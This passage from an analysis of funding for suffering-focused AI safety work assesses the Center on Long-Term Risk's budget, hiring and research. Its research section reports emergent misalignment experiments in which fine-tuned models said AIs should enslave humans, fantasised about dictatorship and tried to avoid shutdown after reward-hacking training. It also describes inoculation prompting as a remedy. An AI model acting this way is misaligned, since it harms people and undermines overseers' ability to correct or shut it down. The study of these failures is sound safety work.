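A donor must also decide how quickly to spend. Cook and Corlouer found that AI safety funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and up to 35% if AGI is likely by 2030 and hard to make safe. They estimated that actual spending at the time was no more than 3%. When Cook allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs, the best fixed rate was 4–6%. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a different model, in which the best rate never exceeds 5% even if AGI comes early. In Cook's model,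 a funder who wrongly expected AGI in the medium term would do an estimated 40% better by changing plans after learning it was coming soon (Cook 2022, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*).

The S-shaped curve complicates this advice for a small field. In Cook and Corlouer's model, rich funders spend enough to reach the steep part of the curve immediately, while poorer ones save until they can. By contrast, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) favours early investment. It models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and making its AI more capable. Safety knowledge reduces every later danger, so knowledge gained early protects against more of them. In Gan's baseline scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%.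 These figures follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. Gan's company also starts with a working safety programme, whereas a donor who saves for worst-case safety work is waiting for a field large enough to use the money, which will come too late if AGI arrives first.

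## What worst-case funding has bought and what more would buy

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) accounts for most of the spending by self-described s-risk organizations. Its budget has shrunk and grown again since 2022, which gives donors some evidence of what difference funding makes.

### A shortfall and a recovery

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began in 2011 as a student group in Switzerland and has concentrated on research since 2019. In late 2022 it ran short of money. CLR said in its appeal for 2023 that it had cut its planned budget by 30% and that staff had accepted voluntary pay cuts, which left it with enough money for six months. Another $750,000 would extend that to nine months and give it time to seek a grant from a large funder. With $2.17 million it could last twelve months and reverse some of the cuts. Only the top target of $3.18 million allowed for a slightly larger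 team.

Most of this money would have kept existing work going. That can be as valuable as paying for new work if the organization would otherwise close, but it is worth little if other donors are about to step in, as they did in this case. The Center on Long-Term Risk's unrestricted reserves rose from £1.54 million to £2.56 million during 2023, according to its *Annual report and financial statements* (2023).

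Still, CLR lost its community-building staff, and Clifton, who became executive director in August 2023, wrote that uncertainty about funding had kept it from hiring a replacement immediately. If a donor had guaranteed one salary early in 2023, that would probably have paid for several months of work that nobody did. By December, when CLR had more than a year's spending in reserve, the same guarantee would have added much less.

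The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) spent 17% more in 2024 than the year before, but its visible output barely changed. Its *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) lists the same four areas of research progress as the previous year's. CLR took ten summer fellows in both years, and its introductory course had 23 participants, down from 24. These are crude measures, and research can take more than a year to appear. One of the 2024 fellows, Niels Warncke, soon became a lead author of the best-known paper CLR has contributed to.

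Clifton stepped down in January 2025. Tristan Cook, who co-wrote the model of AI safety spending, became managing director, and Mia Taylor became interim research director. Taylor (2025) announced in *Summer Update 2025* that she would leave for Forethought in August. She expected to do more good working on other long-term priorities, largely because she did not share CLR's suffering-focused values.

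The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) aimed to hire three researchers in 2025, according to its *2025 Plans*. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* names only one hire, Daniel Tan, who came from the summer fellowship. CLR began the year with about 13 months of spending in reserve, so a lack of cash is unlikely to be the main reason for the shortfall in hiring.

### The appeal for 2026

In December 2025 CLR asked donors for $400,000 to buy computing power and hire three to five people: one to three empirical researchers, a researcher to study when its interventions would be safe to use, and a community coordinator. At CLR's average cost of about $185,000 per employee, these hires would cost between $555,000 and $925,000 a year, so $400,000 would have paid for five to nine months.

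Some of the money was also meant to maintain CLR's 12-month reserve target. An organization with that target must add $200,000 to its reserves if it raises its yearly spending by $200,000. Only half of a $400,000 grant would then pay for work in the first year, and the other half would protect the new jobs if later funding failed.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) does not give the result of the appeal, but CLR did fund some of the posts, either from new donations or from reserves. Vili Kohonen joined the empirical team in June. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* also lists, without start dates, Anton Gonzalvez-Hawthorne as an empirical researcher and Santeri Tani as research community manager, a post much like the planned coordinator's. Tan began a sabbatical with another alignment team in May, which CLR said might become permanent, and he is no longer on the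 staff list.

That list has nine staff, six of them researchers. The Charity Commission's figure of 17 for 2024 may include part-time staff and summer fellows, but even so, the new hires seem to have replaced people who left more than they enlarged the organization. (CLR also has four research affiliates, under a programme it launched in June for people who work independently on s-risks.)

### Research on malicious personas

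CLR's most influential recent work is about emergent misalignment, in which training an AI model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it malicious in general. In the original experiment, published in February 2025, Warncke, Jan Betley of the research group Truthful AI and their colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, for instance saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never gave malicious answers to these questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

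CLR then contributed to a paper on reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Taylor and her co-authors fine-tuned models on more than 1,000 examples of fairly harmless cheating. After this training, GPT-4.1 wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down. In another case study, CLR found that emergent misalignment can occur even if the training examples contain no misaligned behavior.

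CLR also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it before anyone uses the model. Because the instruction accounts for the behavior, the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. For example, if all the training answers are in Spanish and in capital letters, and the training instruction asks for Spanish, the model will later answer in English but still use capital letters.

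OpenAI and Anthropic both followed up on this research. OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside affected models that corresponded to a toxic persona, and showed that training them on a few hundred harmless examples could restore normal behavior. Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat in realistic coding tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced its other misbehavior by 75–90%, though it kept cheating. Anthropic said it had begun using this technique to train Claude.

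This is good evidence that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) can produce useful research, but it's harder to say how much of the benefit came from its funding. Researchers elsewhere did much of the work on emergent misalignment, and CLR acknowledges that Anthropic did some of its work on inoculation at the same time. Without CLR, developers might have had the technique only a few months later. Researchers are also still working out the technique's limits, and one of CLR's own 2026 publications argues that a confounding factor affects some of the results on inoculation.

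*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) identified three areas that AI companies had little incentive to study and that might progress slowly without outside money. These were "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them), multi-agent safety, which includes conflict between AIs, and designing systems to be safe from the start. Within a year, two companies were studying emergent misalignment, which fits the description of model organisms fairly well. The case for outside funding now looks stronger for research on conflict than for research on personas.

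### Safe Pareto improvements

CLR's other main line of research is safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to AI bargaining that leave no party worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni gives the example of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource. If neither can see the other's choice in time, both may make the demand, and then neither can back down.

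A safe Pareto improvement wouldn't require the AIs to agree on a fair split. They could instead agree that if bargaining failed, they would simulate a war and accept its outcome. Suppose the resource is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning, and a real war would destroy 80 of the 100. Each side can expect 10 from a real war and 50 from a simulated one. (The simulation would have to leave out sentient soldiers, or it would create some of the suffering it was meant to prevent.)

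The agreement can go wrong if it makes the AIs more aggressive. An AI no longer deterred by the risk of war might demand 80% instead of 60%, then meet a rival that had not joined the agreement and would fight. DiGiovanni therefore wants to know when an AI's demands would stay the same whether or not the other side joined. He and two colleagues found conditions under which each AI would choose to join, but their results assume that the AIs commit independently and can verify how the other would have responded to different commitments.

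DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, so CLR's work makes a difference only if they otherwise wouldn't. If there is an 80% chance that AIs would adopt them unaided, CLR can affect at most the other 20%. He worries most that people or early AIs will accidentally rule these improvements out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. Writing an exception into the rule in advance would prevent this with little downside.

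No AI company is known to have adopted a safe Pareto improvement. CLR held a workshop on proposals for companies in February 2026 and published its research agenda in April. It was also testing whether current models would make commitments that rule out these agreements. CLR plans to ask companies to keep the option open where this takes little effort, not to make expensive changes to training.

Progress has been slow. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at CLR in 2016, and Baumann published the idea a year later. Clifton planned to draft a manual in early 2024 to help the people overseeing advanced AIs prevent disastrous bargaining mistakes. By the end of 2025, CLR had summarized some of its internal work on the manual. The delay is partly understandable, since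 the AIs that would need these agreements don't exist yet, but it gives a donor little evidence that another $1 million would soon produce a safeguard that anyone uses.

### Useful research and reduced severity

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) chose its empirical agenda partly for reasons other than its direct effect on suffering. It called the work "capacity-building research", meant to develop expertise, a reputation and relationships with AI companies, and the work has succeeded in this. That doesn't show that CLR can turn its reputation into measures that make failures less severe, which so far it has mostly been preparing to attempt.

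A donor can estimate the gap with invented numbers. Suppose malicious AIs account for 20% of expected severity, inoculation prompting would remove a tenth of that, and CLR's work raised the chance that developers had such a technique in time by 5 percentage points. CLR would then have reduced expected severity by 0.1%, the same reduction expected from a grant of only about $144,000 in the running example. If CLR had raised the chance by 50 percentage points, the reduction would be 1%, the amount expected from $2 million. A donor can't tell from the papers alone which estimate is closer.

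Outside opinions don't settle the question either. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) included in its appeal for 2023 a testimonial from Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations. He wrote that CLR had occasionally made "small amounts of legible-to-me progress", and wished it spent less effort on what he saw as obvious dead ends. He also thought that nobody else was even trying to do its job. He acknowledged that this was faint praise, but it is close to the argument from neglectedness, since a tiny field may only be able to show small amounts of progress.

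### Money, people, mentors and projects

CLR received a record number of applications for its 2025 summer fellowship but accepted only four people, compared with ten in each of the two previous years. It said it kept the group small to ensure good mentorship and a high standard for hiring. More money could have paid for more fellows that summer, but not for more senior researchers to supervise them.

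The same limit appeared in 2026, when the Center on Long-Term Risk described progress on safe Pareto improvements as "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity". Of its eight summer fellows, six worked on personas and only one on safe Pareto improvements, under an outside mentor. It also created a four-week online course in the subject, partly to find potential hires. A donor could pay for more such courses, but the people they train will need time before they can train others.

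Some evidence also points to a shortage of projects. CLR runs a small fund for outside researchers, which made three grants totalling £31,533 in 2023 and ended the year with £128,044 unspent. In 2024 it gave away £128,874, again in three grants, and had £127,507 left. The fund may have been saving for later years, but in 2023 it could have made several times as many grants of the same size.

Money could become the main limit again. CLR's income fell in 2024 even though the Swiss charity that used to run it was passing on donations as it closed down, and that source won't last. In the comments under Clifton's appeal for 2024, a reply to a reader described talent and funding as both important constraints on s-risk work, and a donation of about $100,000 a year as potentially very impactful. Both constraints can apply at once, because an organization may need more money to offer one good researcher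 a secure job but be unable to find five such researchers if the money arrives.

### What sympathetic funders do

Macroscopic Ventures could have covered the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s $400,000 appeal with about 1.3% of what it gave away in 2025. It knows CLR unusually well, because CLR has advised on its grants. If Macroscopic believed that CLR's next researcher would do 100 times as much good as a mainstream one, it would be strange not to fund the post.

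If Macroscopic has equalized marginal returns across its grants, the next dollar to CLR does about as much good as the next dollar to Macroscopic's other causes, such as AI welfare and animal welfare. Giving to CLR could still be a very good use of money by suffering-focused standards, but a donor would have no special reason to choose it.

Macroscopic may instead have left the gap for other donors, or filled it after the appeal. Forethought has described another obstacle. Its work was so unusual that it depended mainly on private donors who shared its outlook, and they could not easily fill its funding gap, even though Longview and Coefficient had both endorsed it and were recommending it to donors. Forethought also had many strong job candidates and expected money to limit how many it could hire. A neglected organization can therefore have room for more funding, and not all of CLR's neighbours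 share its difficulty in hiring.

However, the two organizations compete for some of the same people. When Taylor moved to Forethought, it gained a researcher, but the other organization lost its research director. In the running example, hiring someone away from mainstream work loses work worth only a hundredth as much as the new job, while hiring them away from an equally good worst-case project loses work worth nearly as much.

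### When a grant adds little work

A grant counts only to the extent that it leads to work that wouldn't otherwise happen. If 30% of a worst-case grant funds additional work, the donor's ratio falls from 100 to 30. The other 70% might replace money from another funder, sit in reserves that CLR never needs, or pay someone who would have done the same research without it.

| Share of the grant that adds work | Donor's ratio | Donor's ratio with a 10% overlap |
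|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 4.8 |
| 60% | 60 | 2.9 |
| 30% | 30 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.5 |

The table assumes that every mainstream grant adds its full value, which is too generous because a donor who gives $100,000 to a mainstream group may only save Coefficient $100,000. If only 60% of mainstream money funds additional work, a worst-case share of 30% gives a ratio of 50 instead of 30.

Money that replaces another funder's isn't necessarily wasted. Suppose CLR's work is 100 times as good as mainstream alignment work, and 70% of a donation to CLR replaces money from Macroscopic, which then spends that money on projects 10 times as good as mainstream work. The donation is then 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10, or 37, times as good as one to mainstream work. If Macroscopic spent the money on mainstream work instead, the donation would be about 31 times as good.

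The share also depends on what the donor pays for. In early 2023, a guaranteed salary for a community manager would have added a good deal. A general donation to an organization with a year's reserves and few qualified candidates may add little for some time. A donor could ask CLR what the money would let it do that its reserves wouldn't. Paying outside mentors for work on safe Pareto improvements would address the limit CLR describes.

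### Whether early grants build a field

The strongest reply is that counting only the work a grant pays for leaves out the people and money it attracts later. CLR's fellowship supports this. At least nine of the 57 fellows from 2020 to 2025 later joined CLR's staff, including Cook, DiGiovanni and Warncke, who now lead the organization and its two main lines of research. Without earlier money for the fellowship, CLR might have had few people who could use a grant today.

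Other fellows went to organizations such as Redwood Research and Longview. They may have taken a concern about s-risks with them, which would make mainstream work overlap more with worst-case work. But some would probably have found jobs in AI safety without help from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). In 2022, CLR was in contact with more than 150 potential contributors but thought that perhaps five to ten could become really valuable to its community.

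If only 30% of a grant adds work, each dollar of added work would have to attract another $2.33 of equally useful work to bring the donor's ratio back to 100. The best example of later money is in research on cooperation between AIs, which CLR helped develop. Macroscopic committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation five years before the $10 million fund for multi-agent safety. Even if that commitment was the only reason for the new fund, and all the new money was as useful as the old, each dollar attracted 67 cents. At that rate, the donor's ratio would rise from 30 to 50.
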